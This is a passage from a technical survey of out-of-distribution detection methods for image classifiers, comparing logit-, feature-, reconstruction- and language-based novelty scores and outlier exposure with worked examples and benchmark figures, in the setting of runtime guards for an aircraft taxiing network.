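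At a high temperature T, 1/p_max is approximately K − (1/T)Σ_j(f_max − f_j), so the score depends on the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. At T = 1, it depends mostly on the gap to the second-highest logit. For example, the logits (10, 9, 0) and (5, 0, 0) have top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99 at T = 1, so the second input looks more familiar. Their total gaps are 11 and 10, so the first looks more familiar at T = 1,000. For the digit classifier that mistook clothing for digits, Cheng and colleagues report that T = 3 with a cut-off of 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing while preserving performance on digits.

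Liang, Li and Srikant justified the second change by observing that the same small alteration tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. This change requires the system to compute a gradient and run the network again, which adds delay at every frame.

Choosing ODIN's settings is a bigger obstacle for a guard. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes trying temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and several values of ε, then keeping the pair with the lowest detection error on a validation set. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method used a validation set of half familiar and half out-of-distribution images, and repeated the search over 21 values of ε for each out-of-distribution dataset. An engineer who does not know what unfamiliar images the vehicle will encounter cannot run that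 search.

### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 8 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two later scores keep that information.

The maximum logit score is s(x) = −max_k f_k(x). Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) because the softmax score works poorly with many similar classes. If a network with 1,000 classes gives five dog breeds a logit of 10 each and every other class 0, the maximum logit is 10 but the top probability is only 0.2, so the softmax score flags an ordinary dog as novel.

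The energy score combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_k e^{f_k(x)/T}

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" recommends T = 1 because higher temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate. A higher energy E(x) means the image is less familiar. With T = 1, the energy is close to the negative of the maximum logit, because −E(x) lies between max_k f_k(x) and max_k f_k(x) + log K, where K is the number of classes. For three classes, −E(x) exceeds the maximum logit by at most 1.1.

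The case against softmax scores in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" rests on the identity log max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k(x), where p_k is the softmax probability of class k, f_k is its logit and E is the energy. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which a threshold can separate.

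Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is aligned with the density of the data, meaning how common an input is. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum, so it tends to lower the energy of training images. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits. It is the same for logits of (2, 1, 1) and (10, 9, 9), which have different energies, so it cannot by itself make energy follow density. The evidence that energy follows density in practice is experimental.

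### Two inputs with the same probability

These two sets of logits show how much the scores can disagree. The thresholds are invented, and the last row uses an assumed average activation vector of (10, 1, 1) for the first class.

| Score | Logits (2, 1, 1) | Logits (10, 9, 9) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, flag below 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Flags both |
| ODIN without the image change, T = 1,000 | 0.3336 | 0.3336 | Same decision for both at any threshold |
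| Maximum logit, flag below 5 | 2 | 10 | Flags the first |
| Energy, flag above −5 | −2.55 | −10.55 | Flags the first |
| Distance used by OpenMax | 8.0 | 11.3 | Second looks less familiar |

Which decision is better depends on whether the guard is meant to catch unfamiliar images or wrong answers. If familiar images usually have a top logit near 10, the first image has activated the network unusually weakly, and a guard against unfamiliar images should flag it. The second has activated the network strongly, but for three classes almost equally. A guard against wrong answers should probably flag both, because even if the predicted probability were accurate, the network would be wrong 42% of the time. The probability may be inaccurate on unfamiliar images, because conventional calibration methods assume that every input belongs to a known class, as *MetaMax* (2022) points out. Yucen Lily Li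 and colleagues (2025) similarly object that OOD scores in general don't measure what users want to know.

### The first benchmark results

Liu and colleagues compared these scores on a WideResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They tested it on six outside datasets, including images of textures, house numbers and scenes. The table gives averages over the six.

| Score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
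|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 0.911 | 74.6% | 0.774 |
| Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |

These were strong results in 2020, but the guard would still have accepted a third of the outside images in the easier task and nearly three-quarters in the harder one. The gain over softmax also varied. On textures, energy reduced FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but also reduced AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852, so it was better than softmax on the first measure and worse on the second. Retraining the network with outside images lowered the error rates much further.

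The energy score is still used because it needs no extra data or changes to the network. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes it as an effective detector for networks that are already trained. The table covers only small photographs, and most of its novel inputs are very different from the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

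Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), which many image networks apply after each layer.

A network with one input and two classes shows the effect. Its training data lie between −1 and 1, with class A on the left and class B on the right. Its logits are f_A(x) = 2·max(0, −x) and f_B(x) = 2·max(0, x), so f_B exceeds f_A by 2x when x is positive.

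| Input x | Probability of B | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 0.88 | −2.13 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −4.02 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | −10.00 |

The confidence keeps rising with distance, so any threshold that accepts the training example at 1 also accepts every larger input. Raising the threshold rejects real examples before it rejects distant ones. Temperature scaling does not help, because it changes the gap from 2x to 2x/T, which still grows without limit. ODIN also changes the image, which moves the input further towards high confidence.

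The general proof follows the same pattern. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Each logit is then a linear function of α plus a constant, so the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin and its class's softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

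The theorem is about probabilities and does not determine how energy behaves. In the sketch above, energy is even more misleading than softmax. If the logits for positive x were instead 0 for B and −2x for A, every probability and the training loss on those inputs would stay the same. But energy would rise from −0.13 at x = 1 to almost 0 at x = 5, and a well-placed threshold would flag the distant input. Whether energy flags it therefore depends on a shift common to both logits, which the usual training loss does not constrain.

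The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so they cannot move infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until normally trained networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Scaling and clipping resembles overexposure in a camera, although a noise image is much cruder than an image of a runway in glare.

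Some other architectures are less prone to overconfidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit sums contributions that shrink with distance from stored training points, so the network assigns nearly equal probability to every class far from those points. Hein and colleagues conclude that fixing the overconfidence requires changing the network or its training. Training on noise made distant overconfidence harder to produce but did not eliminate it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) report in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that an earlier method builds an estimate of data density into the network's confidence, which guarantees uniform uncertainty far from the training data but gives no meaningful guarantee for images close to it.

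### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network misclassified 5.2% of CIFAR-10 test images and 24.0% of CIFAR-100 images, and every score also worked much worse on CIFAR-100. Two data sets cannot establish a link between classification accuracy and detection, since CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways. Vaze, Han and colleagues studied the link systematically in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022). They found that a classifier's accuracy on its known classes correlated strongly with its ability to reject unknown ones across network designs and training losses, both on the standard small benchmarks and on ImageNet.

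"Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" reports that an ordinary classifier, trained more carefully and scored with the maximum logit, achieved the best results of the time on several open-set benchmarks. When a leading specialised method was improved in the same way, the remaining difference was marginal. Some of the progress credited to new open-set methods may therefore have come from better-trained classifiers, which gives engineers a reason to improve the classifier before looking for a better score. The paper also finds that networks that are more accurate on known classes tend to be better at detecting new ones. But this correlation is between whole networks, so it does not show which images a given network will wrongly accept, and it concerns new classes rather than rain or darkness.

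Later work has complicated the finding. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which Vaze co-wrote, found that scores sensitive to the magnitude of the network's features performed well on large data sets, whereas outlier exposure, the best method on the small benchmarks, did not. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, suggest that logit scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself. This would fit the correlation, because a more accurate classifier has probably learned more features whose absence it can detect. It also implies that when a picture contains both a familiar object and a novel one, the familiar object keeps the logits high. A classifier trained on runway markings could therefore give a normal score to a picture of a clear centre line with a deer beside it.

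## Scores computed from internal features and from the input

A classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, produces a feature vector φ(x), often with 512 or more entries. Each logit is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. There are far fewer logits than features, so many different feature vectors give the same logits. An image can therefore have ordinary logits but very unusual features, and a score computed from the features may flag it. Some of these scores also suit networks without logits, such as the taxiing network that returns only an offset and a heading, because those networks have a penultimate layer too.

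### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class averages. The novelty score is

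s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation from a class average relative to the normal spread in that direction. Suppose a class has its average at the origin and two independent features with variances 4 and 1. The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4²/4 = 4, and the point (0, 3) has 3²/1 = 9. By Euclidean distance, (4, 0) is farther from the average, but (0, 3) is less typical of the class because the second feature rarely varies that much.

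The covariance matrix also captures correlation between features. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.4 and (1.5, −1.5) scores 45. Each feature is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean in both cases, so checking one feature at a time would treat the two points alike.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by relating it to softmax. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such distributions. This does not strictly follow, because other distributions could also lead to softmax probabilities. As experimental evidence, they report that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original classifier.

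Two refinements account for much of the method's early success. One alters the image slightly before scoring, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance. The other computes distances at several layers and takes their weighted sum. The table gives results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD set.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 67.5% | 0.899 |
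| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with altered image | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain distance performed well below ODIN, and the refinements again require choosing settings. Lee and colleagues say that training data alone are enough for this, but *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the combination of layers on the grounds that finding the best weights requires explicit OOD data. Most later work uses only the penultimate layer, although dropping the early layers can make detection worse, since they sometimes gave the better score in Lee and colleagues' tests.

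### Directions that carry no information

A squared Mahalanobis distance adds up one term for each independent direction in feature space. If 500 directions follow the same normal distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images, their terms add up to about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If one more direction contributes 1 for a familiar image and 9 for an unfamiliar one, the difference of 8 is too small to stand out from the variation in the other 500 terms.

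Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this pattern with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

s(x) = min_c [MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)]

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training features without regard to class. Directions that do not separate the classes contribute nearly the same amount to both distances, so they mostly cancel when the relative score subtracts MD_0 from MD_c. The relative score raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, although the softmax baseline already reached 0.801. With a large pre-trained image model that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on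 CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one (0.944 against 0.931). They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features. For a network without classes, MD_c and MD_0 are the same, so the relative score is always zero.

Choosing better directions would greatly improve detection, but no one knows which to choose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used both familiar and OOD features to pick the directions with the highest AUROC, which raised it by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

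The length of the feature vector can cause a separate failure. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that lengths vary far more than a normal distribution with shared covariance would allow, and that images with short feature vectors get low novelty scores whatever their source. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors. The plain distance fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. Of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, it failed 10 with one common network and 14 with another. A covered camera lens also produces a nearly uniform picture, so it could cause the same failure.

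The correction is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. The two networks then passed all 17 tests. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks did not improve, and two of them already had well-behaved feature lengths.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the normalised features z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ of the training images. The novelty score of a new image is the distance to the k-th closest of them:

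s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The user has to choose k. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can make a strange input look familiar. With a large k, the guard may flag ordinary examples of rare classes. If a traffic sign has only 20 training images and k is 50, for example, the 50th neighbour belongs to some other sign.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It finds the D directions along which the training features vary most and takes the part r(x) of a new feature vector that lies outside them. Familiar images should have a small r(x). A constant α, set on training data, scales its length to the typical size of the largest logit, and the result acts as the logit of an extra class:

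s(x) = e^{α‖r(x)‖} / (e^{α‖r(x)‖} + Σ_k e^{f_k(x)})

Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by α‖r(x)‖ + E(x), where E is the energy score at T = 1. Suppose the ordinary logits are (6, 2, 1). If the extra logit is 2, the probability is 0.02, and if it is 8, the probability is 0.88. A softmax or energy score would be the same for both images. The designer has to choose D, and a poor choice either leaves familiar variation in r(x) or removes the unfamiliar part from it.

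Two sets of published tests show how much the ranking of these scores depends on the network. The first column of the table comes from Müller and Hein. The other two come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), which used ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The OOD datasets differ, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

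| Score | FPR95, 44 ImageNet networks | FPR95, ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes | FPR95, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52.7% | 45.3% | 57.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 39.0% | 53.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 38.1% | 50.5% |

Mahalanobis distance beats the softmax baseline by ten points in the first column but loses to it by more than fifteen in the others. ViM accepts the smallest share of outside images in every column, but that share is still at least 38%. Li and colleagues also found that neither ViM nor the relative distance gave a worthwhile gain over plain Mahalanobis distance on vision transformers, a newer type of network. If a network maps a new class to the same features as a known one, no score computed from those features can separate them.

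### Activation patterns and boxes

Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of software and hardware, instead want a guard that accepts every training image by construction, and they avoid assumptions about distributions. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2018 monitor that records which neurons in a layer are on (above zero) for each training image, as a string of ones and zeros. The monitor flags any image whose string is not in the stored set.

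A binary decision diagram stores the set of on/off neuron patterns compactly as a graph. A lookup checks one neuron at a time and follows the branch for "on" or "off", so it takes time proportional to the number of monitored neurons. Finding the neuron order that gives the smallest graph is computationally hard, so engineers use rules of thumb.

Exact matching is strict, so the monitor can instead accept any string that differs from a stored one in at most κ places. If the stored strings are 1100 and 1010, then 1110 passes with κ = 1 and 0011 does not. The number of accepted strings grows quickly with κ. With 40 neurons and one stored string, the monitor accepts 41 strings at κ = 1 and 821 at κ = 2.

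Box monitors such as Outside-the-Box record how large the values are. The version that Cheng and colleagues describe widens the training range of each neuron's value v_i by a small margin δ:

m_i = min v_i − δ,  M_i = max v_i + δ

A box monitor flags an image if any neuron's value falls outside that neuron's interval. A single box can contain large empty regions between groups of training images, so one extension clusters the features and draws a box around each cluster.

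Another extension uses the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation to set an interval, and flags an image only if more than a set number of neurons fall outside their intervals. This tolerance is needed because, if each of 512 neurons stays within three standard deviations on 99.7% of familiar images and the neurons vary independently, only about 21% of familiar images have every neuron inside its interval. The 99.7% figure assumes a normal distribution. Cheng and colleagues recommend using Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only 89% within three standard deviations.

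The guards give different results on the overconfident one-input network described earlier. The network has two hidden neurons, max(0, −x) and max(0, x), and its training data lie between −1 and 1.

| Guard | x = 1 (edge of the training data) | x = 5 | Decision on x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | off, on | off, on | Accepts |
| Box (upper limit 1, δ = 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 5 | Flags |
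| Mahalanobis, evenly spread data | 6 | 486 | Flags |
| Nearest neighbour, normalised | 0 | 0 | Accepts |

The pattern monitor accepts x = 5 because the same neuron is on for every positive input. More generally, an input's pattern stops changing once the input moves far enough from the training data, so the monitor can catch the input only if that pattern is new. Normalising maps every positive input to the vector (0, 1). It therefore helps with vectors that are too short, but it removes the evidence that a vector is too long.

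### What the monitor proofs cover

A proof about the layers after a box monitor can assume that their input lies in the box. Verification tools can often analyze the last few layers of a network separately from the rest. The tool checks whether any point in the box leads to an unsafe output. If none does, no image that passes the monitor can produce an unsafe output.

Suppose the final step of a taxiing network computes the offset as 0.5v₁ − 0.4v₂, and the box is 0 ≤ v₁ ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ v₂ ≤ 5. Every accepted image, including any that nobody has collected, then gives an estimate between −2 m and 4 m. This proof bounds the network's output, but the controller's proof needs a bound on the difference between the estimate and the aircraft's true offset. A rain image with features inside the box could produce an estimate of 0.2 m when the aircraft is 5 m from the centre line.

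Other proofs concern false alarms. In 2021, Cheng published a construction that guarantees no alarm on a training image whose pixels each change by at most Δ. For each training image, it calculates and stores the range of values that every neuron could take under such changes. If a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and a training image has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the neuron's value is 0.6. With Δ = 0.1, the value could range from 0.3 to 0.9, so the monitor accepts any value in that interval.

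This removes alarms caused by harmless sensor noise around the training images. It does not cover a new image of a different stretch of runway, which may differ from every training image by far more than Δ. It also sets no limit on false acceptances, and a larger Δ can only increase them. The guard is certain to accept a training image that an attacker has altered by less than Δ, even if the network's output for it is wrong.

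### Reconstruction error and likelihood

Other detectors score the image itself, using a second model trained on familiar images. An autoencoder compresses an image x to a short code and then rebuilds it as g(x), and the novelty score is the squared difference between the two, ‖x − g(x)‖². The code is meant to have room only for the kinds of variation found in training, so an unfamiliar image should come back distorted.

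A powerful model may rebuild unfamiliar images well. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The model was trained on ImageNet, but it often accurately restored noisy texture photographs of a kind absent from its training data. As a detector, it failed badly on those textures and did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. Plain images are also easier to rebuild than detailed ones, so a runway under smooth snow could have a lower reconstruction error than the same runway on a clear morning.

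A likelihood model estimates the density p(x) of familiar images, and the novelty score is −log p(x). Li and colleagues show with one-dimensional data that a more accurate density does not always give a better detector. Familiar values follow a normal distribution centred at 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred at 2, and both have variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable centre μ, so a value's novelty score increases with its distance from μ.

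| Model's centre μ | Fit to the familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact | 0.855 |
| −1 | Worse | 0.919 |
| Far below −1 | Very poor | 0.921 |

The exact model treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although the unfamiliar values lie mostly on the right. A model centred far to the left treats larger values as more unusual, which is the best possible ranking here. The best ranking orders values by the ratio of the two densities, p_OOD(x)/p(x), which equals e^{2x−2} in this example and rises with x. Estimating p(x) more accurately improves only the denominator of this ratio.

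The example is weaker as practical advice. If the unfamiliar values were centred at −2 instead, the exact model would still reach 0.855, but the model centred far to the left would fall to 0.079, much worse than chance. An engineer who does not know where unfamiliar inputs will lie has good reason to prefer the accurate model. Still, the example shows that a better fit alone is not evidence of better detection.

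The same effect appeared on real features. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to a standard classifier's ImageNet features, using the covariance matrix from the Mahalanobis method. They then moved that matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which corresponds to Euclidean distance. The fit to familiar data got worse at every step, while detection of new classes improved. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on a network trained on CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance. The choice of covariance matrix therefore needs testing on the network in question.

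Density models can also assign higher likelihood to some OOD images than to images from the training distribution, as several groups reported in 2018 and 2019. In the best-known case, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

Even a perfect density model of familiar images can assign higher density to unfamiliar ones. For example, familiar images might have 100 independent Gaussian pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, while unfamiliar images differ only in having variance 0.25. The model's log-density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. That sum averages 100 for familiar images and 25 for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar images almost always have higher density. Fog similarly reduces the contrast of a camera image, so a likelihood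 guard could rate a foggy runway as more familiar than a clear one.

One response is to test whether an image is typical, for instance whether its sum of squares is near 100. This test would catch the low-contrast images. Li and colleagues object that the choice of quantity is arbitrary. For example, an image whose pixels are all 0 is very atypical by its sum of squares but perfectly typical by its average pixel value.

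### Cost, memory and access

The table compares storage for a hypothetical network with 512 features, ten classes and 40,000 training images, at four bytes per number. "Network internals" means the guard must read values from inside the network, which the supplier of a closed perception unit may not allow.

| Score | Stored data | What the guard reads | Usable without classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
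| Mahalanobis | 1.1 MB | Network internals | Yes, with one overall average |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.1 MB | Network internals | No |
| Nearest neighbour | 82 MB | Network internals | Yes |
| ViM | About 1 MB | Network internals and logits | No |
| Activation patterns | Up to 2.6 MB before compression | Network internals | Yes |
| Boxes, one per class | 40 KB | Network internals | Yes, with one overall box |
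| Reconstruction or likelihood | A second network | The image only | Yes |

Nearest-neighbour storage grows with the training set, reaching about 4 GB for a million images with 1,024 features each, and a simple search compares each new image with all of them. Engineers can store a subset, but this may leave out rare but acceptable conditions. Reconstruction and likelihood models need no access to the perception network, so their scores do not indicate whether that network handles an unusual image correctly.

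More elaborate feature scores take longer to compute. The method of Stoica and colleagues measures how far an image's features would have to move before the network chose a different class, averages this distance over the other classes, and treats a short distance as a sign of novelty. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 13.8%, against 50.5% for ViM, but on CIFAR-10 it only matched existing scores, so the large gain needs independent confirmation. With 100 classes, it took 8.74 milliseconds per image on a server processor. A faster approximation of the same distance took about 0.53 milliseconds. A vehicle processing ten images a second has 100 milliseconds per frame, enough for either method unless its onboard computer is much slower than the server.

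## Detectors that use outside examples or labels

The scores described so far use only the network and its familiar data, which don't show where unfamiliar inputs will lie. Some detectors also use pictures of things outside that data, or words for those things.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure means training the network to be unsure on a collected set of outside images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to a classifier's usual training loss:

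L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first term is an average over familiar images x, each with its correct class y. The λ term is an average over outside images x′, and it is smallest when the network gives each of its K classes a probability of 1/K. For example, if a network that chooses among three heading bands is given a photograph of a kitchen and outputs probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the outside term is 3.08. If the probabilities are all equal, it is 1.10.

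The weight λ sets how much the outside images count in training, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A larger λ makes the network less confident on outside images but may also make it less accurate on familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy barely changed. They chose these values on separate outside data and kept them for every test, whereas ODIN's settings had depended on the test set.

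They fine-tuned already trained classifiers for ten passes through the data and scored images with the softmax baseline. The table gives the average AUROC over several outside datasets, none of which the classifiers saw in training.

| Familiar images | Softmax baseline | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
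| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The paper also reports an "FPR95", but there it means the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outside images. On CIFAR-100 this share fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, so a guard using that threshold would still have raised an alarm on more than a third of familiar images.

The taxiing network has no class probabilities to even out, but outlier exposure also works on density models, so one can be used instead. Hendrycks and colleagues penalised a density model of CIFAR-10 images whenever an outside image was not less likely than a familiar one by a set margin. Such models tend to assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, and the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

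The energy-based variant comes from Liu and colleagues. Like the usual training loss, the outlier exposure loss does not control the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses. Their loss acts on the energy E directly:

λ · (E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²])

The loss pushes familiar images below the energy m_in and outside images above m_out. With example margins of −10 for m_in and −5 for m_out, an energy of −7 gives a squared penalty of 9 for a familiar image and 4 for an outside one. The designer must choose both margins and the weight λ.

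### Which outside images help

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outside images for the CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. Using only 50,000 of the remaining images, instead of all of them, made a negligible difference.

The variety of the outside examples mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to ten classes from CIFAR-100 had an average area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) of 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved on the baseline.

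The outside images did not have to resemble the unfamiliar images the detector later encountered. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at flagging emojis. Familiar images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting anything else.

Outliers that are too easy to recognise can also lead the network to rely on superficial cues. In the text experiments, processing the outside text to look more like the familiar text improved detection significantly. Similarly, if all of a taxiing aircraft's runway images come from one wing camera and all the outliers come from the web, the network may learn to tell the cameras apart, and a deer photographed by the wing camera would then look familiar. Giving the hardest outliers more weight improved results on the hardest novelties, but made the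 detector slightly worse at flagging noise.

### The cost under covariate shift

Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy under covariate shift. They trained two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure at λ = 0.5, using TIN-597 images as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on all six semantic benchmarks except handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the natural photographs used as outliers.

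Li and colleagues then tested both networks on photographs of CIFAR-10's classes from other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, frost and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, although Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect at the same λ. Different training procedures may explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly adjusted an already trained classifier, while Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 passes, using two outside images for every CIFAR-10 image.

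This loss of accuracy affects the inputs that matter most for a guard. A taxiing network has to cope with moderate rain, and if training with outliers makes it less accurate in rain, the result is either more alarms or more errors beyond the proof's bound. An engineer could avoid the loss by training a separate detector with the outliers and leaving the perception network unchanged, but the detector's score, like a likelihood model's, would then indicate little about the perception network's errors.

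### A class for everything else

Another way to use outside images is to add an output for "none of these" and train the network to choose it on outliers. The K known classes then no longer have to share all the probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the extra output reaches

p_{K+1}(x) = w·q(x) / (w·q(x) + (1 − w)·p(x))

where p is the density of familiar images, q the density of the collected outliers, and w the share of outliers in training. This ranks images by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is ideal if future novelties follow q but can work poorly if they do not.

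Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. When they tested it on the remaining classes, the extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Two outlier classes are very few, and the results on variety suggest that a broader set would have done better. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were weaker detectors than ordinary classifiers, even with outlier exposure. Li and colleagues think an extra class could work if its examples represent the novelties the system will encounter, but they consider this unrealistic for driving, where each novelty is different.

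### Names instead of pictures

Vision-language models make it possible to describe outside things in words. CLIP converts an image and a phrase into vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. The user supplies the names of the known classes, and the detector needs no further training. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compare seven detectors of this kind. One of them, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the highest probability. If the temperature T is large compared with the spread of the similarities ℓ, that probability is approximately

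1/K + (max ℓ − mean ℓ) / (K·T)

MCM therefore measures how far the best match stands out from the average one and ignores how good the best match is.

With only known names to choose from, a novel object can still stand out as the best match for one of them. NegLabel therefore adds a long list of outside names taken from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. Its score is the share of the total similarity that goes to known names:

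S(x) = sim(x, known) / (sim(x, known) + sim(x, outside))

S is the share of softmax probability that goes to the known names. A low S indicates a novel image, so the novelty score is 1 − S. Suppose the known names are "cat" and "truck", and a photograph of a deer has similarities of 0.22 and 0.17 to them. If each similarity s is given the weight e^{s/0.01}, softmax over the known names alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. If "deer" is added as an outside name, with a similarity of 0.30, S falls to 0.0003.

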